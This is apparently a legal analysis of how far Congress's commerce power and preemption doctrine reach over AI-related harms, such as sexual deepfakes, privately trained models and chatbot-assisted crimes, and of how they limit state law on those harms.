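| DEFIANCE Act bill, passed by the Senate in 2026 | Making, disclosing, or soliciting and receiving a sexual deepfake without consent, or possessing one with intent to disclose it | Conduct that "is in or affects interstate or foreign commerce" or "uses any means or facility" of it |

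Congress created the 2022 civil action in a law renewing the Violence Against Women Act, whose earlier right to sue the Court had struck down. The new action again lets a victim sue the person who wronged her, and she can recover her actual losses or a fixed $150,000 under the U.S. Code's *Civil action relating to disclosure of intimate images*. But she must now prove the link to commerce in her own case. In 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Alabama listed that link as one of three things a plaintiff must show, along with the disclosure of the image and the defendant's disregard of consent.

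Congress's TAKE IT DOWN Act (2025) made it a federal crime to use an "interactive computer service" to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated images. That term covers most online applications and services, according to the Congressional Research Service report *The TAKE IT DOWN Act*. An offender can go to prison for up to two years if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a minor. The act also requires platforms to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request. The commerce power supports this requirement even more firmly, because most platforms are businesses operating across state lines.

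The act's ban on threats is less secure. It punishes anyone who threatens to publish such an image in order to intimidate, coerce or extort, and it has no commerce requirement of its own. A man who told his former girlfriend face to face that he would post a deepfake of her might commit the federal crime without using a computer. A court would probably uphold the ban as a way to protect the internet from the threatened misuse, but it is the part of the act most like the 1994 right to sue.

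The first sentencing under the act did not test this. Cole (2026) reports in *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars for 15 Years* that James Strahler received 15 years for crimes that included real and AI-generated sexual images and threats of violence against numerous victims. No single offense under the act carries more than three years, so the sentence must rest on several offenses or on other laws as well.

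The DEFIANCE Act would add a right to sue over deepfakes. The Senate passed it on January 13, 2026, but it has stalled in the House, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote on* (2026). Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026) reports that the House had not voted on it as of early December. If the House does not pass it before this Congress ends in early January, supporters will have to start again in the next one.

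The Senate-passed text of the *DEFIANCE Act of 2025* takes nearly the opposite approach to the one Congress took in 1994, when it collected extensive evidence about commerce but left out a jurisdictional element. The new bill includes that element in every claim over a deepfake, but its findings concern depression, isolation, fear and loss of privacy. They mention interference with victims' employment but do not directly address interstate commerce. This is probably the safer approach, because courts have given jurisdictional elements much more weight than findings.

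Disputes over child sexual abuse images show that the wording of the jurisdictional element still matters. The federal statutes once required that an image travel "in interstate or foreign commerce." In United States v. Schaefer (2007), the Tenth Circuit held that proof of an internet transmission was not enough and that prosecutors had to show the image had crossed a state line. Congress amended the statutes in 2008 to cover anything that affects interstate commerce or uses any facility of it, and courts now accept internet use alone. The Eleventh Circuit held in 2009 that even transmissions entirely within one state were sufficient under a law against enticing minors.

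Other statutes keep the narrower wording, and the appeals courts disagree about what it requires. According to the Congressional Research Service, three have held that using the internet is enough, while two require proof that the communication crossed a state line. In October 2025 the Tenth Circuit applied the stricter reading to a man who had altered business records on a Utah website. Prosecutors had shown that people used the site from within Utah but not that his changes ever left the state, so the federal wire fraud law did not cover them.

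The TAKE IT DOWN Act also has the narrower wording. If a student posted a deepfake to a forum whose server and readers were all in Utah, the Tenth Circuit might hold that the federal crime does not cover the post.

Such cases should be rare, because internet traffic often takes an indirect route. In *United States v. Kammersell* (1999), a man in Utah sent a bomb threat to his girlfriend's work computer, also in Utah, and the message passed through a server in Virginia. That routing was enough for the federal law on interstate threats to apply. LexPlug's *United States v. Kammersell* notes that the court also rejected his appeal to the "spirit" of *Lopez* because the threat law, unlike the gun law in *Lopez*, had an explicit jurisdictional element.

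The commerce power therefore covers the posted deepfake. The weakest step in this argument concerns statutory wording, which Congress could fix by amending the statute, as it did in 2008.

### The same image, made and kept at home

If the man makes the deepfake on his own computer and shows it to nobody, current federal law on intimate images does not apply. The 2022 civil action requires disclosure, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act requires publication or a threat to publish. One claim in the DEFIANCE Act would cover him even if he never intended to show the image to anyone, provided he made it knowingly and knew or recklessly disregarded that the woman did not consent and that it was likely to harm her.

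She would still have to connect the making of the image to interstate commerce. She could point out that he had downloaded the model from the internet, or that his computer came from another state or country. She could also argue that the computer is itself a facility of interstate commerce, since courts have described computers and smartphones as instrumentalities.

Courts have accepted this last kind of link in other laws. The federal carjacking statute requires the car to have moved in interstate or foreign commerce, and several courts have found that requirement met when the theft happened outside the state where the car was made. Courts have upheld the rewritten Gun-Free School Zones Act on similar grounds.

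The federal prosecution of Steven Anderegg in Wisconsin relies on similar facts. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (2024) charges him with making obscene images of minors, possessing them and sending them to a minor. The government says he made the images on his laptop with Stable Diffusion, a downloadable image generator, and concedes that they do not show a real child. To prove the link to interstate commerce, it planned to show that the laptop came from outside the state and that he got the image generator online.

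On August 25, 2026, the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal of the possession charge on First Amendment grounds and left the other charges in place, according to the opinion reproduced in LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026). The Supreme Court held in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) that the government may not punish a person merely for possessing obscene material at home. The appeals court thought *Stanley* still applied because the images showed no real child.

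The government argued that the interstate link made Anderegg's case different from *Stanley*. The trial judge had already answered that the films in *Stanley* "almost certainly moved in interstate commerce too," and the appeals court agreed. Judge John Lee added, quoting the Supreme Court, that jurisdictional elements "normally have nothing to do with the wrongfulness of the defendant's conduct." He did not decide whether a shipped laptop is enough for the commerce power, because Anderegg's appeal did not depend on that question, but his opinion shows that a link to interstate commerce does not override a separate constitutional right.

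Congress might also be able to reach private images by treating them as part of a larger market. In *United States v. Maxwell* (2006), the Eleventh Circuit upheld a federal ban on possessing child sexual abuse images even if neither the images nor the materials used to make them had ever crossed a state line. Following *Raich*, the court reasoned that Congress was suppressing an interstate trade and that private possession could undermine that effort.

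It is harder to apply this to a deepfake of a coworker that never leaves one laptop. People sell software that makes such images, and the DEFIANCE Act's findings mention hundreds of apps. But the man who made the image has not bought or sold it, and keeping it to himself does little to supply anyone else. Congress would have a much stronger market argument for regulating the apps. The Eighth Circuit is now reviewing a Minnesota law aimed at software that makes fake nude images, according to Kosseff (2026) in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*.

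A federal ban on making such an image would probably survive a commerce challenge today if it had a jurisdictional element and the plaintiff proved it. Without one, it would probably fail. The argument for the ban is weakest on this element because it excludes so little. Nearly every computer contains parts from another state or country, so proof of shipment does little to separate local from interstate conduct. If the Supreme Court required the interstate link to relate to the wrong itself, a federal ban on private image-making would be among the first laws at risk.

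The wording of the DEFIANCE Act could bring that question before a court. The law that Anderegg faces expressly covers images made with shipped materials, but the bill has no such clause. Suppose he copied the model from a friend's drive and worked offline. The woman would have to argue that making one private image "affects" interstate commerce, or that an unconnected laptop counts as a facility of interstate commerce. Courts generally read "affecting commerce" as a sign that Congress meant to use its full power, so they would have to decide how far that power goes.

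### A hobbyist's private model

Suppose Congress required a license to train any AI model, even a small one that a hobbyist trains on her own letters. She sells nothing and lets nobody else use the model. She resembles Filburn and the patients in *Raich*.

The government's best argument is that she is producing something that other people buy. Under Justice Stevens's definition in *Raich*, producing a commodity is economic activity even if nobody is paid. A person with her own model may not need to subscribe to a commercial one, just as Filburn did not need to buy wheat. One hobbyist's effect would be trivial, but a court would add up the effects of everyone like her and defer to Congress's judgment about the total.

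A private model could also reach the market, as the *Raich* majority feared home-grown marijuana might. A model is a computer file, so its owner can send copies to any number of people. If Congress wanted to keep dangerous models out of circulation, it could reasonably conclude that exempting private ones would defeat that purpose.

Her model also fits the precedent less well because it is not interchangeable with other products. In *Raich* the Court described marijuana as "a fungible commodity for which there is an established, albeit illegal, interstate market." One bushel of wheat can likewise replace another, but a model trained on one woman's letters is not a substitute for a commercial chatbot, and few people would want it.

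Congress also has not yet enacted a broad scheme for AI that her training could undermine, whereas the marijuana ban covered the whole market. That may not matter if her training counts as producing a commodity, since Justice Stevens treated such production as economic in itself. It would matter a great deal if a court decided that her private training was not economic, because the government would then have to show that regulating her was a necessary part of some larger regulation, as Justice Scalia required.

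The license requirement would probably be valid as applied to her, because courts defer heavily to Congress under *Raich*. The weakest step in the argument for its validity is describing a private file as a commodity. The requirement would be much more vulnerable to challenge if the Supreme Court narrowed *Raich*, as the distiller in *Ream* has petitioned it to do. A law limited to models above a certain size or cost would avoid most of this difficulty, because the people who train such models are mostly companies with customers.

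### The argument that AI is always interstate

Some supporters of federal control would reject these distinctions because they see AI as interstate by nature, so Congress can regulate any use of it, even one that looks local. Ashley Baker and Jeffrey Depp of the Committee for Justice, a conservative legal group, argue this in *A Federal AI Moratorium Is the America-First Policy the Constitution Requires* (2025). They point out that each use of AI involves users, developers, data centers and power supplies in many states, and they call it "algorithmic interstate commerce."

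In a commentary published by the R Street Institute, Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer make the related point that developers gather training data from across the internet and train on computers in many places. The finished model consists of files that "do not have a fixed geographic home." The White House's March 2026 legislative framework similarly called AI development an "inherently interstate phenomenon with key foreign policy and national security implications," according to the law firm MBHB's *Constitutional Collision* (2026).

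MBHB also draws an analogy to *Raich*. Using a chatbot sends data to and from servers, which consumes bandwidth and electricity. Both are commodities with interstate markets, so a court might treat a conversation with a chatbot much as the Supreme Court treated home-grown marijuana.

The argument is persuasive for most commercial AI. When a customer in Ohio uses a chatbot that a California company runs on servers in Virginia, the service crosses state lines. The Supreme Court has also accepted that the commerce power grows as commerce does. In a 1992 passage quoted in Justia's *The Commerce Clause as a Source of National Police Power*, Justice O'Connor wrote that "activities once considered purely local" had come within the power because they now affect the national economy.

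Baker and Depp's claim about "each instance of use" does not hold, however, for someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it offline on her own computer. Her data stays in her house, and she uses no company's server. The computer and the model came from elsewhere, but that fact concerns the origin of her tools rather than what she does with them.

The electricity analogy has a different weakness. In *Raich*, Congress was regulating the marijuana itself, while electricity is only something that a chatbot uses. If buying power for a device brought everything done with it under the commerce power, Congress could regulate reading by electric light. A better analogy would compare the marijuana with the model or the service, as in the hobbyist's case.

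The Institute for Policy Innovation's *Congress Must Preempt State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* makes the broadest version of the argument, asserting that "Anything that happens over data networks is inherently interstate," including an email to a person in the next room. If that gave Congress power over whatever people do with the network, Congress could regulate most of what anyone does with a computer, including schoolwork, family arguments and medical advice.

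The same piece argues that federal regulation of state education would violate the Constitution. But students now do much of their work over data networks, so the piece's own premise would help Congress justify regulating schools. In *Lopez*, the Court rejected a theory that would also have let Congress regulate schools, because that theory set no limit on federal power.

Other supporters of federal control accept a limit without explaining where it falls. Baker and Depp write that the Commerce Clause was meant to promote commerce, "not to allow Congress to regulate any activity involving interstate commerce." Frazier and Thierer likewise deny that "all algorithmic activities automatically default to federal oversight." Both positions are sensible, but they are hard to reconcile with the claim that AI is interstate because its parts and data come from many places. Cars, telephones and kitchen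 knives also contain parts or materials from many places, and nobody thinks that Congress may therefore punish every stabbing.

The objection from *Lopez* has limits. The Court rejected a long chain of economic effects in that case, but most internet laws depend on the use of a channel or instrumentality of interstate commerce, which requires no such chain. Courts have already accepted very broad statutes on that basis, including the federal hacking law, which covers any computer connected to the internet, even smart appliances and fitness trackers. The Congressional Research Service concludes that extending federal law to mere internet use is "for now more of a policy consideration than a legal one."

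But the hacking law covers only specific attacks on computers, not everything people do with them. Congress could similarly write an AI law that prohibits particular misuses of an online model or sets duties for the companies that supply it. Its claim to authority would be much weaker if it took over the law of assault because a chatbot was involved, since the network would then be incidental to the wrong being punished.

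## What a state gains when a harm lies outside the commerce power

A state may gain protection from federal interference when a harm lies outside the commerce power, because Congress might be unable to override the state's law and courts might have no basis for striking it down under the dormant Commerce Clause. The state gains no new authority, because its police power covers the harm either way. The protections against Congress and the courts are fairly strong when a state acts against a person who attacks his neighbor, but they help much less when it acts against the company that supplied the AI, and most disputes over state AI law involve companies.

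The protection also has a drawback, because Congress cannot use the commerce power to help victims of a harm that the power does not reach. Most states wanted that help in *Morrison*.

### Why Congress could not override the state's law

The argument against federal override has three steps:

- A federal statute overrides state law only if it rests on a power that the Constitution gives Congress.
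- The commerce power does not reach some local, noneconomic harms, such as an ordinary assault.
- Congress therefore cannot use the commerce power to override a state's law on those harms.

The most secure point is that preemption needs an enumerated power. The Supremacy Clause ranks valid federal law above state law, but it gives Congress no power to legislate. The U.S. Supreme Court relied on this point in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), which struck down a federal ban on states authorizing sports betting. A federal court order in *United States of America v. State of California et al* quotes the two conditions that *Murphy* set for preemption. The federal provision must exercise a power that the Constitution gives Congress, and "pointing to the Supremacy Clause will not do." It must also regulate private people or firms, not the states. The National Association of Attorneys General's *The Law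 of Preemption* (2020), a guide for state lawyers, lists constitutional limits on congressional power among the doctrines that limit preemption.

In *Murphy*, the Court also explained what a valid preemption clause does. When Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, it included a clause that looked like an order to the states not to regulate certain matters. The Court said the clause in effect gave the airlines a federal right to do business free of those state rules.

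By the same logic, a federal law that stopped states from punishing assaults planned with a chatbot would give attackers a federal right to commit those assaults. Congress could create that right under the commerce power only if the power extended to assault, and the Court's reasoning in *Morrison* implies that it does not.

The state's protection comes from the limits of the federal power, not from the states' traditional role in punishing assault. For about a century after Chief Justice John Marshall died in 1835, the Court treated the Tenth Amendment as withdrawing some local matters from Congress's powers, according to Justia's *Supremacy Clause Versus the Tenth Amendment*. It no longer does. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2025) cites Haaland v. Brackeen (2023), a case about the adoption of Native American children, in which the Court said that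 the Constitution puts no "firewall" around traditional state subjects when Congress validly uses its powers.

It is less clear which harms the commerce power does not reach, because under *Raich* Congress may regulate local conduct as part of a wider scheme. Justice Scalia based this power on the Necessary and Proper Clause and extended it to noneconomic conduct that the scheme must cover to work.

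A state could lose a law on a private AI harm if Congress passed a comprehensive statute on image generators, with one national rule for what people may make with them, even at home. A stricter state ban on making sexual deepfakes in private might then give way, even though making an image without sharing it is neither economic nor interstate activity. The government would have to show that separate state rules for private use would undermine the national rule. It could hardly show that for assault, because a national market in AI services would work just as well with state assault laws in place.

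### Other federal powers that might reach the harm

The argument concerns only the commerce power, and other federal powers have already overridden state homicide law in a few cases. In 1890, the Supreme Court upheld the release of a deputy federal marshal whom California was holding for murder (In re Neagle). He had shot a man while guarding a Supreme Court justice, and the Court held that California could not try him for carrying out his federal duty. A treaty also generally protects foreign diplomats from prosecution, even for murder.

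If the United States joined a treaty on AI, the treaty power might let Congress regulate some local uses that the commerce power does not cover. Congress used a treaty this way to protect migratory birds. Federal courts had ruled in the 1910s that it could not do so under its ordinary powers. The United States then made a treaty about the birds with Britain, which acted for Canada, and Congress passed a new law to carry it out. The Supreme Court upheld that law in Missouri v. Holland (1920).

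The Court has been wary of applying laws that implement treaties to local crime. In Bond v. United States (2014), federal prosecutors used the law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention against a woman who had spread chemicals on the car, mailbox and doorknob of her husband's lover. The victim suffered a minor burn on her thumb. The Court held that the law did not cover the crime because Congress had not clearly said that it meant to reach ordinary local assaults. The Court therefore did not have to decide whether the treaty power would have allowed Congress to reach them. A federal prosecutor who used a law implementing an AI treaty to charge someone with a chatbot-assisted assault would probably meet the same objection.

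Congress's defense and foreign affairs powers matter more for the models themselves. In 1948 the Court upheld federal rent control under the war power even though the fighting had ended, because the war had caused the housing shortage. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a set of recommendations to Congress, gives national security as one reason to bar states from regulating AI development. The defense and foreign affairs powers are a plausible second basis for federal law on models that could help someone design a biological weapon, but a much less plausible one for federal law on a fight between neighbors.

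Congress can use its spending power to pay states to change their laws, but a state can refuse the money. The Court has also limited how much funding Congress may threaten to withhold. Congress could perhaps pay states to repeal their laws on AI-assisted assault, but the spending condition would not override the law in a state that declined.

Congress may also enforce the Fourteenth Amendment, mainly against state governments. If a state's police deliberately used facial recognition to single out people of one race, Congress could forbid it even if state law allowed it. Congress could not use the amendment to override the state's law against a private attacker, because *Morrison* limited this power to wrongs by the state and its officials.

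### Whether the dormant Commerce Clause also drops out

The dormant Commerce Clause limits the states even when Congress does nothing, so a state would want protection from that too. The argument for it runs as follows:

- Courts infer the dormant Commerce Clause from the words that let Congress regulate commerce.
- "Commerce" means the same thing when courts limit the states as when they decide what Congress may do.
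- If a local harm is not commerce for Congress, it is not commerce for a court reviewing a state law, so the dormant Commerce Clause does not apply to the state's law on that harm.

Justice William Brennan wrote in note 2 of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hughes v. Oklahoma* (1979) that the definition of commerce is the same whether a court relies on it to restrict a state law or to support a federal one. Oklahoma had made it a crime to take minnows from the state's natural waters and ship them out of state for sale. The state's criminal appeals court upheld the law because it protected the streams from depletion and left hatcheries free to export, according to the opinion reproduced in the Environmental Law Reporter (1979). The Supreme Court struck the law down and overruled *Geer v. Connecticut* (1896), which had allowed states to keep wild game out of interstate trade.

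Justice Stevens repeated the rule in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Camps Newfound/Owatonna, Inc. v. Town of Harrison* (1997). Maine exempted charities from property tax but limited the exemption for those that mainly served people from other states, including a summer camp. The town argued that the camp's services were local because the children received them in Maine. Stevens answered by citing the 1964 case in which the Court let Congress ban segregation in hotels. Since that case treated a hotel's trade with travelers as interstate commerce, he reasoned, the camp's trade with visiting children was also interstate commerce when Maine taxed it.

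The history also supports giving "commerce" a single meaning for both the states and Congress. According to FindLaw's annotated Constitution, the Supreme Court heard roughly 1,400 cases under the Commerce Clause before 1900, and most were about state laws. Judges therefore worked out much of what "commerce" means while deciding how far to restrain the states, and later applied that meaning to Congress.

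"Commerce" means the same thing in dormant Commerce Clause cases as in cases about Congress's power, but this protects state laws less than it might seem to. A court applying the dormant Commerce Clause asks what a state's law does to interstate commerce, and the law may burden that commerce even if the harm it addresses is not commercial. In *Hughes v. Oklahoma*, the state had a noncommercial aim, protecting its streams, but its law blocked sales across the state line. Justice Stevens made a similar point in *Camps Newfound/Owatonna v. Town of Harrison*, a Maine case. He quoted older cases about the reach of federal law, which said that if interstate commerce "feels the pinch," it does not matter how local the cause is.

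A state's assault law, applied to the attacker, burdens no interstate trade and treats residents and outsiders alike. The dormant Commerce Clause therefore does not threaten it, whether or not assault lies outside the commerce power, so the state gains very little here. Legal scholars have given little attention to the relationship between the commerce power and the dormant Commerce Clause. Klein observes in *The Environmental Commerce Clause* that few authors go beyond noting that courts inferred one from the other.

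Due process would still limit how far the state's law reaches. In BMW v. Gore (1996), an Alabama man discovered that his new car had been repainted before he bought it. The jury awarded him $4,000 for his loss and the $4 million in punitive damages he had requested, which was his loss multiplied by the roughly 1,000 repainted cars sold across the country. The Alabama courts cut the punitive damages to $2 million, but the Supreme Court still found them grossly excessive. It held that Alabama could not punish BMW for sales that were lawful in the states where they took place. A jury in a chatbot case could punish a company for a death in its own state, but not for lawful sales to customers elsewhere.

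### When the defendant is a company

The main difficulty for the states is that they can often prevent a local harm most effectively by regulating a company that sells across state lines. Even if the harm has nothing to do with commerce, the company's sales are commerce, and Congress can protect them from state law.

Congress has done this for guns with the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005, which bars most lawsuits against gun makers and sellers over crimes other people commit with their products. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania's *Gustafson v. Springfield, Inc* (2025) shows how the act divides responsibility for a death. In 2016 a 14-year-old boy found a handgun at a friend's home and thought it was unloaded because someone had removed the magazine. He pointed it at 13-year-old J.R. Gustafson and pulled the trigger, and a round still in the chamber killed J.R. A juvenile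 court found the boy responsible for involuntary manslaughter under Pennsylvania law. J.R.'s parents also sued the manufacturer, Springfield Armory, and the store that had sold the gun, arguing that the gun's design and warnings were defective.

In 2020, a three-judge panel in Pennsylvania ruled for the parents, holding that the act exceeded the commerce power because there was no commercial activity between the family and the gun industry when J.R. died. This is the enumerated-powers argument applied to a company. Schwartz and Appel (2020) objected that the ruling broke with longstanding precedent and invalidated the entire act.

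The panel's court withdrew the ruling and reheard the case with nine judges, who wrote five opinions, none with a majority. The state supreme court then upheld the act in March 2025 and dismissed the suit. It asked whether lawsuits against the gun industry affect interstate commerce, not whether the shooting did. The court reasoned that the industry sells across state lines and that Congress had a rational basis for thinking the suits burdened it. The act also covers only guns that have moved in interstate or foreign commerce, which the court thought set it apart from the laws in *Lopez* and *Morrison*.

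The parents also argued that the act regulated state courts, not commerce. The Pennsylvania justices answered with the airline example from *Murphy*, reasoning that the act regulated gun companies because it gave them a federal right to do business without facing certain suits.

The Justice Department notes that the act does not prohibit suits against individual gun users for the injuries they cause. Congress did not need to preserve those suits to protect the industry, but the commerce argument for the act would have been much weaker if it had also shielded shooters.

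### One killing and two defendants

Suppose a man asks a commercial chatbot how to ambush his neighbor, follows the advice and kills him. The state charges him with murder. The state's wrongful-death law lets a family recover damages from anyone whose wrongful act caused the death, so the neighbor's widow sues the killer and then the chatbot's developer, a company in another state.

Congress could not use the commerce power to block either case against the killer. A statute that did so would give him a federal right to kill without answering to the state, and killing a neighbor is no more economic than the violence in *Morrison*. Typing his plans into an online service would make little difference. Congress could make that use of the service a federal crime, but the state could still prosecute him, since both governments may punish the same act under their own laws.

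The result might change if the state's law were about AI specifically. Suppose the state added five years to a murder sentence if the killer used AI to plan the crime. The extra penalty would apply to his use of a commercial service, and Congress can regulate how people use such services. So Congress could probably override the extra five years, but not the murder law itself.

The widow's suit against the developer rests on the same death and the same state law, but Congress could block it. She accuses the company of designing and selling a dangerous product, and designing and selling a chatbot is commerce. The Pennsylvania court's reasoning about guns would apply with little change.

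The White House proposed such a shield in its March 2026 framework, which would bar states from penalizing developers for "a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models." Jenner & Block's *Takeaways from the White House's Framework for Artificial Intelligence* compares this to the legal protections for gun makers. But the framework would also let states enforce generally applicable laws against AI developers and users, and a wrongful-death law is generally applicable. The two recommendations conflict in the widow's case, and Congress would have to decide which prevails.

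How the widow framed her claim might then matter. Tran (2026), in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, points out that an AI response depends on both the product's design and what the user typed, so it is hard to say where the company's responsibility ends and the user's begins. The widow would call the missing safeguard a design defect, and the company would say she was blaming it for a customer's crime. The gun law settles that dispute in the companies' favor. It allows suits over defective design, but if a deliberate criminal act caused the gun to fire, that act counts as the only cause of the injury. Congress could write the same rule for chatbots.

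A state may be able to use the exceptions in a federal law that shields an industry from lawsuits. The federal gun law allows suits over knowing violations of a state statute on the sale or marketing of guns. In 2021 New York passed such a statute, which requires gun companies to take reasonable steps against trafficking and theft. The industry argued that the federal act preempted it, but the Supreme Court left the New York law in place in June 2026, according to Insurance Journal (2026). New York kept its law because of the exception Congress wrote into the federal act, not because gun violence is a local matter.

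The widow's position would be stronger if no company were involved, for example if a friend had trained the chatbot as a hobby and given it to the killer on a memory stick. Congress could still argue that home-trained models affect the wider market, as home-grown marijuana did in *Raich*, but that would be a much weaker basis for blocking her suit than the sale of a national product.

The mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 led to nearly the same pair of claims. Lawyers for the family of one victim, Tiru Chabba, allege wrongful death against both the accused gunman and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, according to News From The States. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the shooting, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. Congress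 has not enacted a shield for AI companies like the one for gun makers, so a company in OpenAI's position has to rely mainly on ordinary defenses like these.

Florida is also considering criminal charges. State law can treat anyone who aids or counsels a crime as if they had committed it, and *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office, announced an inquiry into whether that covers OpenAI. Congress could forbid such a prosecution even if the charge were murder, because the state would still be punishing a company for how its commercial product responded to a customer.

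Uthmeier has since gone further in a separate lawsuit against the company, asking a judge in September 2026 to halt OpenAI's development of new models until it adopts more safety measures (Kveglis 2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*). Such an order would affect a product that people use in every state. Congress could override it, and OpenAI could challenge it under the dormant Commerce Clause even if Congress did nothing.

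## What protection traditional state authority gives where federal power does reach

A state that sues an AI company over a death can point out that state law provided compensation to families for such losses long before chatbots existed. That history affects how courts read a federal statute whose effect on state law is unclear, but it does not stop Congress from overriding the state's law, because Congress can regulate the company's sales. No federal statute deals generally with the liability of AI companies, so a company that wants to escape state law today has to rely on statutes that Congress wrote for other purposes.

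### The attempt to protect traditional state functions

The Supreme Court once tried to give the states firmer protection. In National League of Cities v. Usery (1976), it held 5 to 4 that Congress could not apply federal minimum wage and overtime rules to state and local employees in "areas of traditional governmental functions," such as police and fire protection. Louk, in a Yale Law Journal note, calls it the first decision in decades to overturn a federal law on federalism grounds.

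In Garcia v. San Antonio Metropolitan Transit Authority (1985), the Court abandoned its 1976 rule shielding traditional state functions from federal regulation. San Antonio's public bus system had told its workers that the 1976 ruling freed it from paying federal overtime, and the Labor Department disagreed. Justice Harry Blackmun, who had voted with the majority in 1976, changed sides and wrote the 5-to-4 opinion. The Court could find no principle to explain why lower courts had protected the licensing of drivers but not the regulation of traffic, or the running of a highway authority but not of a mental health facility. Blackmun concluded that the states' main protection lies in the structure of the federal government, where voters in each state choose the members of Congress.

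The 1976 rule would have done little to protect state AI law even if it had survived. It applied only to federal statutes that regulated "the states as States," whereas a federal statute that blocks state rules for AI developers regulates the developers. *Garcia* matters more when a state uses AI itself. If Congress required every employer to test its hiring software for bias, a state personnel office would have to do so too.

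### How courts read unclear federal statutes

The Supreme Court still gives some weight to traditional state authority when deciding how far federal power extends. In *Morrison*, it treated the states' long responsibility for violent crime as a reason to strike down the federal right to sue. In *Raich*, it gave much less weight to California's authority over medical practice, which did not protect the patients from federal drug law.

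Courts more regularly use traditional state authority to interpret statutes. In *Gregory v. Ashcroft* (1991), Missouri judges challenged a state rule that made them retire at 70. The federal law against age discrimination covered state employers but exempted appointees "on the policymaking level," and lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether judges make policy. Justice O'Connor wrote that Congress must make its intention "unmistakably clear" before courts will read a statute to upset the usual balance between state and federal power. She tied this to *Garcia*, reasoning that if the states have to rely on Congress for protection, members of Congress should at least know when they are voting to displace state authority.

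The Court applied the same clear-statement rule in *Bond*, the chemical weapons case. If Congress banned "harmful use of an AI system" without further detail, a court would be reluctant to apply the ban to a teenager who used a chatbot to write insults about a classmate. But the rule only requires Congress to write more precisely. If Congress named the conduct and had power over it, the rule would not protect the state's authority.

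The presumption against preemption gives traditional state authority similar protection. In Rice v. Santa Fe Elevator Corp. (1947), a case about grain warehouses, the Court said it would assume that Congress had not displaced the states' historic police powers unless that was its "clear and manifest purpose." The Court still held many of the Illinois rules at issue preempted, because Congress had made federal authority over licensed warehouses exclusive.

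The presumption against preemption should cover an ordinary lawsuit over a chatbot, because states have dealt with injuries and fraud for centuries. Companies may argue that it should not apply to AI, which no state has traditionally governed, but Wyeth v. Levine (2009) suggests otherwise. Diana Levine lost her forearm after a clinician injected an anti-nausea drug in a way that let it reach an artery, and a Vermont jury found the drug's warning label inadequate. The manufacturer argued against the presumption because the federal government had regulated drug labels for a century. The Court replied that the presumption depends on how long the states have been present in a field, even if the federal government has regulated it too.

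It is less clear that the presumption against preemption covers California's SB 53, which applies before anyone is hurt. In United States v. Locke (2000), the Court refused to apply the presumption to Washington State's rules for oil tankers because of the long federal role in shipping. The federal government has no comparable history of regulating the training of AI models, which helps the states, but they have no long history there either.

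The presumption against preemption is also weaker where Congress has expressly addressed preemption. Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust (2016) concerned a Puerto Rican law that let public utilities restructure their debts, although the federal Bankruptcy Code expressly barred such state laws. The Court interpreted the clause without applying the presumption. Appeals courts disagree about how broadly that approach applies. The Third Circuit still applies the presumption to product injury claims even when the federal statute has an express preemption clause, but several other circuits do not.

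### How federal law displaces injury suits

Express preemption depends on the wording of the statute's preemption clause. Implied preemption takes three forms, and the cases on dangerous products show how each might apply to AI.

Under field preemption, Congress regulates a subject so completely that it leaves no room for state law. Nuclear safety is the standard example, and the U.S. Supreme Court's *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee Corp.* (1984) shows the limits of the doctrine. Karen Silkwood, a laboratory analyst at a plutonium plant in Oklahoma, tested positive for contamination on three days in November 1974, and inspectors found plutonium in her apartment. She died in an unrelated car accident the following week, and her father sued. The jury awarded $505,000 for the harm and $10 million to punish the company.

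In 1981 the federal appeals court threw out the punitive award in the Silkwood case, reasoning that such a penalty interferes with federal control as much as a state statute does. Two years later, in a different case, the Supreme Court held that states may not regulate the safety of nuclear plants. In 1984 it nevertheless ruled 5 to 4 for Silkwood's father, because Congress had assumed when it set up a compensation scheme for nuclear accidents that people could still sue under state law. An Oklahoma jury could therefore punish the plant for lacking safety procedures that the state could not have ordered it to adopt, a tension the majority thought Congress had accepted. By the same reasoning, a federal licensing system for powerful AI models would not necessarily end lawsuits by people the models harmed.

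Conflict preemption applies when a company cannot obey both federal and state law. The manufacturer in *Wyeth* also argued that it faced such a conflict, but lost because a federal regulation let it strengthen its warning without waiting for approval. Makers of generic drugs won with the same argument in *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011) because federal law required them to copy the brand-name label. An AI company is more like the manufacturer in *Wyeth*. It can usually change a chatbot's warnings or safeguards on its own, so it would struggle to show that federal law prevented it from obeying state law.

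Obstacle preemption, which courts treat as a kind of conflict preemption, is the easiest kind of preemption to stretch. It applies when a company can obey both laws, but the state's law would frustrate what Congress or an agency was trying to achieve. Alexis Geier hit a tree in a 1987 Honda Accord that had no airbag and sued under District of Columbia law. Federal rules had required carmakers to put airbags or other automatic restraints in only some of that year's cars. In Geier v. American Honda Motor Co. (2000), the Court ruled against her, 5 to 4, because the government had deliberately chosen to phase in a mix of devices, and a duty to install airbags in every such car would have undercut that choice. The car safety statute preserved common-law liability, but the majority held that this did not protect a suit that conflicted with a federal rule.

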